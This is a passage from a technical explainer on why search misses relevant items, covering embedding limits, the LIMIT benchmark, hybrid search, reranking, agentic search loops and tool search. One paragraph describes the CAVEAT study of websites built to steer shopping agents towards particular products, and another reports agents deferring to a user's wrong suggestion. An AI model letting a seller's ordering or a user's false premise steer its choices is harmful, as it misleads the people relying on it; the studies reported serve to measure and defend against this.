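Negation causes a similar problem. "The valve closed" and "the valve did not close" have opposite meanings but share most of their words and their topic, so their vectors may be close together. In *NevIR* (2023), Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme tested search models on pairs of documents that differed mainly in a negation, with one query for each document. Most models did no better than random ranking. BM25 helps little because it treats "not" like any other very common word.

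Exact identifiers are also difficult for semantic search. V-101 and V-110 are different valves, but reports about them are otherwise alike, so their embeddings may be nearly the same. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that standard embedding models have blind spots for particular entities, and that a simple classifier could predict which ones. S. Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that embeddings can also miss differences between ordinary words. For example, a search for people who like iced tea may return people who like black tea.

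Finally, a query may combine several conditions, such as "valves that failed in 2023 and were not replaced". The search encodes all of them in one vector, so a passage that strongly matches one condition can outrank a passage that meets them all.

### Which documents can a search return together?

Each combination of conditions also needs its own set of documents. A search for failures in 2023 should return one set of reports, a search for worn seals another, and a search for both a third. Weller, Boratko and colleagues showed in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (August 2025) that the number of dimensions in an embedding limits which sets a search can return.

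Suppose, for example, that the vectors have two dimensions and the same length, so they all lie on a circle. Four reports lie around the circle in the order A, B, C, D. The query is another point on the circle, and the search returns the two nearest reports. These are always neighbours, so the search can return A and B, B and C, C and D, or D and A, but never A and C. If A and C are the only reports about the north pump, the search will always miss one of them. With a third dimension, the four points can be equally far apart on a sphere, and then the search can return any pair.

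Weller and colleagues' theorem covers any number of documents. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query must return exactly that set, and every document in the set must outscore every document outside it by at least 2γ. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy:

d ≥ log(number of possible sets of k documents) ÷ log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof is a packing argument. Queries that return different sets must have vectors at least 2γ apart, and a d-dimensional space can hold at most (1 + 1/γ)^d such vectors. With a score gap of 0.2 and k = 10, the minimum is 33 dimensions for 10,000 documents and 52 for a million.

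Real embeddings have far more dimensions than these minimums, but training may also need far more. Weller and colleagues tested this by adjusting the vectors directly to fit the known correct answers, without a language model. With 45 dimensions, this method stopped working at 626 documents, even though each query had only two relevant documents. Extending the trend suggests a breaking point of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096, though these estimates extrapolate a long way from small experiments.

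### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues then built a test called LIMIT, in which each document lists just under 50 things that a fictional person likes. The test has 50,000 documents and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes quokkas?", each with exactly two relevant documents. All of the relevant documents come from a group of 46 people, because 46 people form 1,035 possible pairs, which is just enough to give each query a different pair and use nearly all of them.

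The task is trivial for a person with time to read the documents, but embedding models did very badly:

| Search method | Recall at 2 | Recall at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 85.7% | 93.6% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| Promptriever | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Embedding | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8% | 4.8% |

The last three models represent each document with one vector. A multi-vector model instead keeps a vector for each token. For each query token, it finds the most similar document token, then adds up these similarities, so a query can still match a single attribute in a long list.

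BM25 did well because the queries and documents used the same words. Weller and colleagues took a version with only the 46 relevant documents and replaced their attributes with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below those of most single-vector models, while Qwen3's fell by 39%.

Later tests showed the same split between methods. Clavié and colleagues measured recall at 100 and found 96% for BM25 and 5% for Contriever, an older single-vector model. *SPARSEUP* (Formal, Erbacher and colleagues, November 2026) compared models trained on similar data and found 6.8% for a single-vector model and 96.2% for a multi-vector one. But exact scores depend on the set-up. For GTE-ModernColBERT, Clavié and colleagues report 87% and Weller and colleagues report 55%.

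Good results on other benchmarks do not predict good results on LIMIT. Of the six single-vector models that Weller and colleagues tested, Qwen3 had the highest average on BEIR, a widely used collection of search tests, but the second-lowest score on LIMIT.

### Does the limit matter in practice?

Several replies accept that embedding models fail on LIMIT but dispute that the number of dimensions is the reason. In January 2026, Wang, Yin and colleagues proved in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that about 2k dimensions are enough to return every set of up to k documents, however large the collection. S and colleagues used a closely related result to show that five dimensions are enough for LIMIT, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in the models that fail on it.

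This does not contradict Weller and colleagues' theorem, because the constructions with so few dimensions allow the score gap to be so small that, in practice, rounding or a slight change in wording would alter the results. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) found that when the gap has to be as large as possible, the dimensions needed grow roughly in proportion to k × log(n ÷ k). Since the logarithm grows slowly, a collection can become a thousand times larger without needing many more dimensions, which helps explain why embeddings work on very large collections.

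The conference version of Wang and Yin's paper shows that in a large collection, the required gap cannot exceed about 1 ÷ √k if every set of k documents must be retrievable. For k = 100, this is 0.1. Weller and colleagues calculated that a million documents would need at least 425 dimensions for k = 100 and 3,296 for k = 1,000, but they assumed a gap of 0.2, which no number of dimensions can achieve in either case. With the largest possible gap, their formula gives minimums of about 335 and 1,900. The limit could still matter for questions with hundreds of relevant items, but only if almost any combination of items might be the right answer.

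Real collections don't require that. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stored document vectors or query vectors were responsible for poor retrieval on 20 datasets. For each query, the researchers used the known answers to calculate a query vector that ranked the relevant documents as high as possible. These ideal vectors achieved recall of at least 95% on nearly all the datasets, while the query vectors that embedding models actually produced rarely exceeded 50% and often fell below 25%. The document vectors were therefore adequate, and the low recall came from the models' query vectors.

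More training had limited benefits. When Wikum and colleagues trained Qwen3's embedding model on some of LIMIT's queries, it learned those perfectly but achieved only 6.8% recall on the rest. A multi-vector model reached 99.8%. When Weller and colleagues trained on similar examples, recall at 10 reached at most 2.8%. S and colleagues raised it from about 1% to 40%, possibly because they split the data differently, but their model's recall at 100 on ordinary web queries fell by more than 40%.

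S and colleagues attribute part of the problem to unfamiliar data, since embedding models are rarely trained on long lists of unrelated likes. They also point to "drowning", in which more irrelevant passages score highly by chance as a collection grows and push the relevant ones down. When they added a million web passages to a set of scientific abstracts, a single-vector model's recall at 10 fell by about 20%. A search that worked well in a small pilot may therefore miss more once the collection grows.

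*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of search tasks for which a single vector would need exponentially many dimensions, while multi-vector embeddings of moderate size are enough. On a benchmark based on these tasks, single-vector models did poorly and improved only slightly with training. Whether the cause is geometry or training, a single-vector search can miss an item that a plain word match would find.

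### Which kind of search misses less?

Neither keyword nor semantic search is better on every collection. Clavié and colleagues compared several methods on the 15 datasets in BEIR, using nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of the first ten results. BM25 averaged 0.419, about the same as Contriever's 0.415. A newer single-vector model, Nomic, averaged 0.521, and the multi-vector GTE-ModernColBERT averaged 0.547.

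The averages hide large differences between datasets. On questions people had typed into Google, Nomic scored 0.598 and BM25 scored 0.285. On a dataset of arguments about controversial topics, BM25 scored 0.667 and Nomic scored 0.298. An average from a public benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which search will miss less on a particular collection.

Some newer methods combine features of both kinds. In learned sparse search, a model gives each text a weight for every word in a vocabulary, including related words that the text does not contain. A document about cars can then match a query about automobiles, and a rare word can still count heavily. Formal and colleagues, who work for the search company Linkup, compared their own learned sparse model with a single-vector and a multi-vector model built on the same base. Recall at 100 was:

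| Test | Single-vector | Multi-vector | Learned sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEIR, 15 datasets | 74.0% | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| Legal paragraphs | 77.2% | 79.9% | 81.5% |
| Forum questions (LoTTE) | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.3% |
| Reasoning-heavy questions (BRIGHT-Pro) | 62.9% | 70.7% | 80.0% |
| LIMIT | 6.8% | 96.2% | 74.1% |

On BEIR the three methods perform almost equally, and each misses about a quarter of the known relevant passages even with 100 results. They differ more on the more specialised tests, where the single-vector model does best on forum questions and worst on reasoning-heavy ones. Linkup was testing its own model, which also had some extra training data, so small differences in the model's favour are weak evidence.

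In BRIGHT, the predecessor of BRIGHT-Pro, a document is relevant if it helps someone reason towards an answer. In one task, the query is a programming problem and the relevant documents are other problems solved with the same technique. The query and document may share neither words nor an obvious topic, so both kinds of search perform poorly. When Su and colleagues introduced BRIGHT in 2024, BM25 had an average nDCG@10 of 14.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the embedding model that then led a major general leaderboard had 18.3.

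Newer models do better on BRIGHT, but it remains hard to learn. Wikum and colleagues trained two embedding models on part of the benchmark. Average recall was 96% and 98% on the training queries but only 15% and 25% on new ones, so the models had evidently memorised which documents went with which queries. A single query may not be enough for a search like this, however good the index is.

### Hybrid search

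Since keyword and semantic search miss different items, running both should miss fewer. Suppose keyword search finds 30 of the plant's 50 relevant reports, semantic search finds 32, and 22 of these are found by both. Together they find 30 + 32 − 22, or 40, which raises recall to 80%. The benefit is smaller when the results overlap more. If semantic search found the same 30 reports plus two more, the combined total would be only 32.

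This is usually called hybrid search, and VentureBeat's *New DeepMind study reveals a hidden bottleneck in vector search* reports that Weller and colleagues recommend it to developers. In Anthropic's test of passages with added notes, combining embeddings with BM25 reduced the share of relevant passages missing from the top 20 results from 3.7% to 2.9%.

The two result lists have to be merged, but BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales. Reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher proposed in 2009, avoids this problem by using only the ranks:

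fused score = sum over the lists of 1 ÷ (60 + rank in that list)

An item that is missing from a list gets nothing for it. Suppose four reports have these ranks:

| Report | Keyword rank | Semantic rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 1/61 + 1/69 = 0.0309 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0323 |
| C | 3 | not returned | 1/63 = 0.0159 |
| D | not returned | 1 | 1/61 = 0.0164 |

B comes first because both searches rank it highly, and A, D and C follow. Merging this way favors reports that both searches find, which often improves the top of the list but can hurt recall. A report ranked 40th by both searches scores 2 ÷ 100, or 0.02, which is higher than the score for D, the top semantic result. If the merged list is limited to ten results, it can therefore leave out reports that only one search found, which are the reason to run a second search.

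A team that cares most about recall can keep every item from both lists, though this also brings in more surplus items. It can also reserve some places for items that only one search found. Neither approach recovers reports that both searches miss. "Gate jammed open" is one of these if it shares no word with the query and the embedding model places it too far from the query.

### Why reranking cannot recover a miss

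A reranker is a slower, more accurate model that reorders the results of a first search. An embedding model turns the query and the passage into vectors separately, but a reranker usually reads them together, so it can check whether a number matches or a sentence contains a negation. Reading every passage this way would take too long, so the system typically reranks only the top 100 or so.

The first search therefore sets a ceiling:

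recall after reranking ≤ recall of the first search's candidates

Suppose the plant's hybrid search passes 100 candidates to a reranker, and 40 of the 50 relevant reports are among them. A perfect reranker puts those 40 at the top. Precision among the first 40 results is then 100%, but recall is still 80%, because the search did not pass the other ten reports to the reranker.

LIMIT is an extreme case. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents in the small version and all 1,000 queries, it answered every query correctly. On the full version, the best single-vector search found only 18.9% of the relevant documents in its top 100 results. Even a perfect reranker could therefore reach at most 18.9% recall with those candidates, compared with at most 93.6% with BM25's top 100.

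Reranking can still improve recall in the final, shorter list. If a relevant report is 70th among the candidates and the language model receives only the top 20, the reranker may move it up far enough to be included. When Anthropic's test used reranking to choose the best 20 passages from 150 candidates, the share of relevant passages missing from the top 20 fell from 2.9% to 1.9%. A team should therefore measure recall for both the candidates and the final results. If relevant items are among the candidates but not in the final results, a better reranker may help. If they are missing from the candidates, the team needs a larger candidate list, a different search method or another query.

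## What does an agent miss when it searches repeatedly?

If no search has returned a relevant item, only another query can find it. In agentic search, the language model writes that query based on earlier results. This recovers many items that a single search misses, but it also makes recall depend on how the agent words its queries and when it stops.

### The search loop

Most search agents follow a pattern known as ReAct:

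1. The model reasons about what it still needs to know.
2. It writes a query, and the search returns a short list of results, often only as excerpts.
3. It may open some of the documents in full.
4. It either searches again or writes its answer.

Text the model has read usually stays in its context window and can shape the next query. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies the search tools and instructions. It also ends the loop if the agent reaches a step limit or fills its context window.

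*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) compared a single semantic search with repeated searches by an agent built at NVIDIA. The agent received a query and the results of the single search, and could then run more searches with the same embedding model. It reworded queries that failed, split complicated ones into parts and used new terms from the results. With Claude Opus 4.5 writing the queries, nDCG@10 was on average 8.7 points higher than for the single search, on a scale of 0 to 100. The gain was 4.9 points on business documents and 12.5 on BRIGHT, the benchmark of reasoning-heavy questions.

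An agentic search took 107 seconds on average, compared with 0.67 seconds for a single search, and the model processed about 764,000 input tokens per query. At $8 per million tokens, that costs about $6 before discounts, roughly a tenth of the cost of reading all 10,000 of the plant's maintenance reports. The gain also provides little evidence about completeness, because nDCG@10 only scores the first ten results.

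### Cumulative recall

To measure how much a series of searches has found, count each relevant item once, however many searches returned it:

cumulative recall after n searches = different relevant items returned by the first n searches ÷ all relevant items

Suppose an agent looks for the plant's 50 reports of the valve failing to close, and each search returns 20 reports:

| Query | Relevant reports returned | New relevant reports | Cumulative recall |
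|---|---|---|---|
| "valve stuck" | 18 | 18 | 18 ÷ 50 = 36% |
| "valve failed to close" | 17 | 9 | 27 ÷ 50 = 54% |
| "valve jammed open" | 15 | 1 | 28 ÷ 50 = 56% |

The three searches returned 50 relevant results, but 22 were repeats, so the agent has found only 28 different reports. It still hasn't found 22 other relevant reports, perhaps because they use the crew's nickname for the valve. The third search added only one new report, which could wrongly suggest that few remain.

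Cumulative recall can't fall as the agent keeps searching, but the agent can still leave items it has found out of its final answer. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find papers that inspired later research. In one example, two agents each retrieved two of the right papers in their first search. One agent kept only one of them in its final ranking, and the other kept neither. Recall should therefore be measured both on what an agent's searches returned and on what it reported.

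### Grep or vectors inside the loop

Keyword search misses items that use different words from the query, but an agent can try other words when a search fails. This makes keyword search more competitive when an agent searches repeatedly than when it searches only once.

Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared grep with semantic search on 116 questions about long chat histories. They tested ten pairings of a model with a harness, using their own Chronos harness and the command-line agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They also varied how the harness delivered search results, either putting them straight into the context window (inline delivery) or saving them to a file that the agent had to open or search (file delivery).

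These are four of the ten pairings, with the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Model and harness | Semantic, inline | Grep, inline | Semantic, file | Grep, file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 83.6 | 93.1 | 81.9 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 75.0 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 75.9 | 93.1 | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chronos | 62.9 | 86.2 | 72.4 | 85.3 |

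When results were returned inline, grep did better than semantic search in all ten pairings, though its smallest lead was only two questions. When results were saved to a file, semantic search did better in five of the ten. For GPT-5.4 in Codex, saving grep's results to a file instead of returning them inline cut accuracy by 38 points on the same chat histories. Some of the loss attributed to a search method may therefore come from how the agent handles the results.

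A second experiment is a reason to be cautious about grep's lead. Sen and colleagues varied the number of irrelevant chat sessions, and in one condition included all of them, as in the first experiment. In that condition, Claude Opus 4.6 in Chronos scored 89.7% with grep and 92.2% with semantic search, reversing the earlier order. In Claude Code, the same model scored 94.0% with grep, compared with 76.7% in the first experiment. Gaps of ten points or more between methods may therefore disappear when the test is repeated.

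Chronos also gave its agents 15 semantic search results before they started, so its grep scores don't reflect grep alone. Questions about chat histories often depend on an exact date or phrase, which suits grep. Sen and colleagues do not claim that grep is better in general.

An experiment with an older model shows that retrying doesn't always make up for missing vocabulary. *Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3 Sonnet, given only keyword tools, with a standard semantic search system. The agent averaged 88% of the semantic system's context recall, but only 71% on questions about one technical paper.

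### What six agents found and missed

Answer scores alone can't show whether an agent failed to find the evidence or failed to use it. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two failures using BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with 830 questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each question gives several clues to a single answer. Human annotators marked the documents that provide evidence for each question, about six on average. About half of these are "gold" documents, which contain enough information to work out the answer.

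Liu and colleagues tested six open-weight models with the same harness and embedding model. Each search returned five results.

| Agent | Correct answers | Average gold recall | Median searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
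| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |

Accuracy followed recall much more closely than it followed effort. GLM 5.1 answered the most questions correctly and searched the least, while gpt-oss-120b answered the fewest correctly and searched the most. Across the six agents, accuracy correlated at 0.99 with cumulative recall after 25 searches, but at only 0.16 with the amount of text in the context window.

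Six agents are too few to draw firm conclusions from correlations, so Liu and colleagues also compared agents on the same question. On the 366 questions where only some agents retrieved gold evidence, agents answered correctly 73.8% of the time when they retrieved it and 2.2% of the time when they did not. Question difficulty can't explain this gap, because the agents faced the same questions. General ability might explain part of it, because an agent that writes better queries may also reason better about the results. When Liu and colleagues adjusted for recall, the stronger agents' advantage over gpt-oss-120b shrank by 56% to 60%, leaving 40% to 44% of it.

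An error counted as a retrieval failure if the agent had found no gold document, and as a failure of use if it had found at least one. Retrieval failures made up 52% to 64% of errors for five of the agents and 48% for Kimi K2.6. The real share is probably higher, because errors where the agent found one gold document but missed another counted as failures of use. These errors made up 43% of gpt-oss-120b's failures of use.

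In 55% to 67% of retrieval failures, depending on the agent, the searches returned no evidence documents at all. Since every agent used the same search engine, the differences in recall between them must come from the queries they wrote. Better queries might still not recover everything, because some documents may be hard to find with this embedding model whatever the query.

### Evidence arrives early or not at all

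Between 78% and 94% of searches in the study added no new evidence, and most of the useful ones came near the start. After five searches, GLM 5.1 had found a gold document for 52% of questions and Tongyi DeepResearch for 29%. After 25 searches, the agents were 4 to 10 percentage points below their final figures, which ranged from 60% to 86%. Liu and colleagues summarise this as evidence arriving early or not at all, but that description fits only if "early" covers roughly the first 25 searches.

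Runs that ended without a correct answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones. Roughly half to two-thirds of the failed runs never found a gold document. They were longer largely because an agent that hasn't found the answer has a reason to keep searching. A long search log is therefore weak evidence that a search was thorough.

Liu and colleagues checked these results on the live web, with 200 questions and four of the agents. GLM 5.1 again had the highest accuracy and the fewest searches, and retrieval failures made up 68% to 88% of errors. In this test, a language model judged whether the agent had found enough evidence, so these figures are less certain than those based on human judgments.

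### Queries that exclude the answer

An agent's early assumptions can keep the answer out of every later search. One BrowseComp-Plus question gave clues to the US state of Idaho, and the answer was the mountain bluebird. One clue was that the state borders a region of a neighbouring country, which GLM 5.1 took to mean that the place could be outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted the remaining clues to fit, and answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 checked one US state after another and found the right answer in 37 searches, one fewer than GLM 5.1 used.

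Checking many candidates doesn't always help. On another question, Kimi K2.6 ran 90 searches without settling on a candidate, while GLM 5.1 identified a key person and solved the question in 37 searches. Overall, GLM 5.1 solved 109 questions that Kimi K2.6 failed, and the reverse was true of 68.

The user can also supply the wrong assumption. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment where agents searched artificial collections with equal amounts of material for a right and a wrong answer. Suggesting the wrong answer before the search reduced accuracy by up to 43.5 percentage points, though the effect varied widely between agents. Some of the drop may have occurred because agents deferred to the user, not because their searches were biased. Telling agents to look for contrary evidence did not reliably help, because those that opened more of it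 were not always more accurate.

A query can also favour one kind of answer even when the agent makes no factual mistake. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial agents on tasks from companies that use them. One task asked for a report on AI agent startups, including those that had failed. The agents searched for phrases like "AI agent startups 2025", which mostly returned news of successful funding rounds. None searched for startup failures or bankruptcies, and none reported the distressed sale of Robin AI, a prominent example. This is only one task, but the same could easily happen elsewhere. If the plant's engineer asks how well the valve performs, an agent might search for "valve performance test" and find years of passed tests, while the failures are in repair reports that never use those words.

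In *ScholarCatalyst*, about half of the relevant papers never appeared in an agent's search results. Follow-up queries can make this problem worse by narrowing the search. In one *ScholarCatalyst* case, they focused on a subtopic and missed relevant papers outside it.

### Stopping too soon

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, used GPT-5 to label the errors in two agents' search logs. The agents had very different weaknesses:

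| Benchmark | GPT-5-mini: stopped too soon | GPT-5-mini: poor queries | MiroThinker-30B: stopped too soon | MiroThinker-30B: poor queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (100 tasks) | 20 | 41 | 4 | 47 |
| BrowseComp-zh (100 tasks) | 38 | 20 | 1 | 25 |
| GAIA (103 tasks) | 41 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| XBench-DS (100 tasks) | 75 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The labels describe the process, and a flawed process can still produce a correct answer. On XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini answered 41% of questions correctly, but the judge found only 19% of its runs free of errors. The agent may have stopped without enough evidence and guessed correctly in some runs, or the judge may have been too strict.

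Stopping early is riskier when someone else controls the order of results. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on websites designed to steer them towards particular products. In all 50 of its failures on the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought an acceptable product, although a better one was further down. Taking the first acceptable option is sensible if the top results are a fair sample of what exists, but a seller or website owner can exploit this habit by choosing what appears first.

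Agents may stop searching too soon on some questions and too late on others because their decisions depend only loosely on the evidence. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents judged search results useless but rarely used those judgments to decide when to stop. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when it was allowed to answer without evidence, whatever its searches had returned. Agents told their search budget tended to stop when it ran out. Changing the budget can therefore save money or allow more searches without making the agent better at recognising when it has enough evidence.

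### Repeating a failed search

An agent can keep searching and still gain little if it repeats itself. Liu and colleagues counted a query as a repeat if it shared at least 85% of its words with the previous one. Repeats made up 5.0% of gpt-oss-120b's follow-up queries and at most 1.5% of any other agent's. On the same question, more repetition was associated with a slightly lower chance of finding gold evidence. This measure probably undercounts repetition, because a semantic search can return nearly the same results for queries that use different words.

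Some apparent repeats had a technical cause. The harness rejected about one in nine of Tongyi DeepResearch's queries because of their format, so those searches never ran. A harness should distinguish a rejected query from one that found nothing. Otherwise, an agent could take the error to mean that no relevant items exist.

### Searches that never happen

An agent sometimes misses information because nothing prompts it to search. *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested this by pairing a direct and an indirect question about each of a set of deaths and departures from office that happened after the models' training data ended. For the death of the computer scientist Tony Hoare, the direct question asked whether he was alive. The indirect question asked the agent to recommend veteran British computer scientists to write the foreword to a new anthology on the history of programming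 languages. The agent answered the indirect question correctly if it did not recommend Hoare.

The researchers kept an indirect question only if the model recommended the outdated person in all three attempts without search, so that a correct answer would reflect a successful search. The scores therefore describe questions likely to mislead the model, and failures should be rarer in ordinary use.

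With the search tools users normally get and high reasoning effort, the median model was 27.5 percentage points less accurate on indirect questions about deaths than on direct ones. The gap was 15 points for questions about departures from office. The models could find the facts when asked directly, but often did not check them when the request only implied that they mattered.

The difference is clearest in Claude Opus 4.7, which answered 96.5% of direct questions about deaths correctly but only 26.5% of indirect ones in a common harness at low reasoning effort. It ran no search for 68% of the indirect questions. When it searched at least twice, it answered 79% correctly. GPT-5.4's accuracy on indirect questions about deaths rose from 35.5% at low effort to 94.5% at high effort. On average across models, nearly all of the improvement at high effort came from searching for changes that the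 models had not checked at low effort.

Telling an agent to verify everything would probably help, but Phukan and colleagues point out that this would be expensive and that many assumptions never appear in the answer. Someone who recommends a speaker rarely writes that the speaker is alive. Similarly, an agent that plans next year's maintenance for the plant's valve may assume that the valve is still in use. If a recent report records the valve's removal, the agent could miss the report even if all its searches work well. Measuring recall query by query would not reveal this miss, because the agent never ran a query to check whether the valve was still in use.

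### Questions that need every item

Most of these tests have questions with a single answer, and the clues in a BrowseComp-Plus question help an agent recognise the answer when it finds it. A request to list every failure of a valve has no similar clue to show that the list is complete. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeepSearchQA* that the agent has to distinguish between not having found another item yet and there being no more to find. Many of the 900 questions in their benchmark ask for complete lists. Some agents stopped before the list was complete, and others added doubtful items to improve their chances of including everything.

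Measured recall on such tasks varies greatly. In *SearchOS-V1* (2026), a single agent filling in large tables with information from the web found 70.2% of the required entries, with a precision of 82.9%. A system of several agents found 79.7%, with a precision of 83.9%, so it still missed about a fifth of the entries.

An agent searching for research papers on a topic can miss most of the relevant ones. *ScholarQuest* (2026) compared three agents on questions with different numbers of correct papers. The best agent found an average of 40.5% of the correct papers when there were 5 to 25, but only 27.8% when there were 151 to 200. All the agents had limited search budgets, which makes long lists harder to complete.

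Agents do much better when someone has already compiled a list. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) tested 20 web agents on finding complete sets, such as the teams in a Korean league or the winners of an election, and details about each member. One agent scored 92.8 out of 100 on F1 for identifying the members, but only 53.7 for rows in which every detail was correct. Neither more searching nor more spending closed the gap. Listing the plant's valve failures is closer to the research paper task, because the failures are spread over many reports and there may be no master list.

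Benchmarks of this kind may also overstate recall. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) points out that if a complete list is hard for an AI system to find, it is also hard for people to compile and check. To address this, Jeong had one agent build each list and another rebuild it from the question alone, then kept only the lists on which the two closely agreed. This removes many mistakes, but it also tends to remove the lists that agents find hardest to complete. If both agents miss the same item, the answer key omits it too.

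## What does a search over tools miss?

When a search misses a tool, the agent may be unable to act at all, whereas a missed document may leave its answer incomplete. Many tasks also need several tools, so a search can find most of them and still leave the agent unable to complete the task.

### Why not show the model every tool?

A tool definition gives the tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the definitions of 35 GitHub tools take up about 26,000 tokens. Arcade, the vendor behind *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, has a catalogue of about 8,200 tools whose definitions total roughly 1.76 million tokens, too many for a one-million-token context window.

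A long list also makes it harder to choose the right tool. Anthropic warns that Claude chooses less accurately once it has more than 30 to 50 tools. Similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`, are a common cause of mistakes.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GatewayBench*, measured this effect on seven gateways, which are software layers between agents and their tools. Four of the gateways list every tool, and three make the agent search. The agents had 150 ordinary tasks in customer management, finance and travel. The researchers then repeated the tasks with up to 1,500 irrelevant tools added. These are the average percentages of tasks completed:

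| Model and harness | All tools listed, none added | All tools listed, 1,500 added | Tools searched, none added | Tools searched, 1,500 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 86.7 | 80.7 | 71.8 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 87.2 | 83.3 | 85.1 | 85.6 |

Adding tools lowered success by 4 to 10 points when the gateway listed them all. With GPT-5.4, adding tools made almost no difference when the agent had to search for them. GPT-5.1 did better with the full list than with search, even with 1,500 added tools, partly because it often skipped the search and called tools that did not exist.

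Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of two or three points mean little. The researchers also removed any added tool that was related to the tasks, but real catalogues contain many near-duplicates, which could make the right tool harder to find, both for a model reading a list and for a search. The difference in token use is clearer. With 1,500 added tools, GPT-5.4 processed about 233,000 tokens per turn when the gateway listed everything and 13,000 when it searched.

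### One request through Anthropic's tool search

Suppose the plant's engineer asks an assistant to open a work order for valve V-101, and the company has connected 400 tools. Anthropic's tool search would handle the request as follows:

1. The company's software sends all 400 definitions to Anthropic's servers and marks most of them as deferred. Anthropic recommends exempting the three to five tools that the company uses most.
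2. Claude's context window starts with those few tools and a search tool.
3. Claude writes a search. Depending on which version the developer chose, this is either a regular expression, such as `work.?order`, or a plain-language query for BM25.
4. The servers match the search against the tools' names, descriptions and arguments, and return up to five tools. Claude can set a higher limit.
5. The servers load the full definitions of those tools into the context window. Claude chooses one and calls it, and can use it again later in the conversation without another search.

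Both versions match words, so they have the weaknesses of keyword search. If the right tool is called `create_ticket` and its description is "Logs a repair request", the pattern `work.?order` won't find it. The limit on results can also hide tools that do match. The pattern `github` might match all 35 GitHub tools, but by default Claude would see only five.

Anthropic advises developers to write tool descriptions in users' own words and to tell Claude which kinds of tools it can search for. Developers can also replace the built-in search with their own, such as one based on embeddings.

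### Why accuracy is not recall

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that tool search improved accuracy in its internal tests with large tool libraries, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gain was much smaller for Opus 4.5, the newer model, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

These figures measure how often the whole system gets a task right, not how often the search finds the right tools. When every definition is in the context window, the model has every tool it needs, so recall is 100%. Opus 4 was still right only 49% of the time. Adding a search could not raise recall any further, so the improvement must have come from having a shorter list to choose from.

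The relationship between the two can be written as:

share of tasks solved = c × s₁ + (1 − c) × s₀

A search's completeness is the share of tasks for which it finds every required tool. The share of tasks an agent solves depends on completeness and on how often the agent succeeds with complete and incomplete sets of tools. Opus 4.5 solved 88.1% of the tasks. If it solved every task with a complete set and none of the others, completeness was 88.1%. If it also solved 40% of the tasks with incomplete sets, completeness could have been as low as 80%. If it made mistakes even with complete sets, completeness could have been close to 100%.

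Arcade.dev tested the search itself by loading 4,027 tools into the beta version and checking whether the expected tool appeared in the results. The expected tool appeared for 14 of 25 tasks with the pattern version and 16 of 25 with BM25. Arcade sells a competing product. The sample is also too small for a precise estimate: if the 25 tasks were a random sample, the true rate for BM25 could plausibly be from about 45% to 80%. At least one of the misses is debatable, because the search returned `Youtube_SearchForVideos` instead of the expected `Youtube_SearchVideos`.

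### Why completeness matters more than recall

Suppose a task needs six tools, and the search has a 90% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding all six is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 53%

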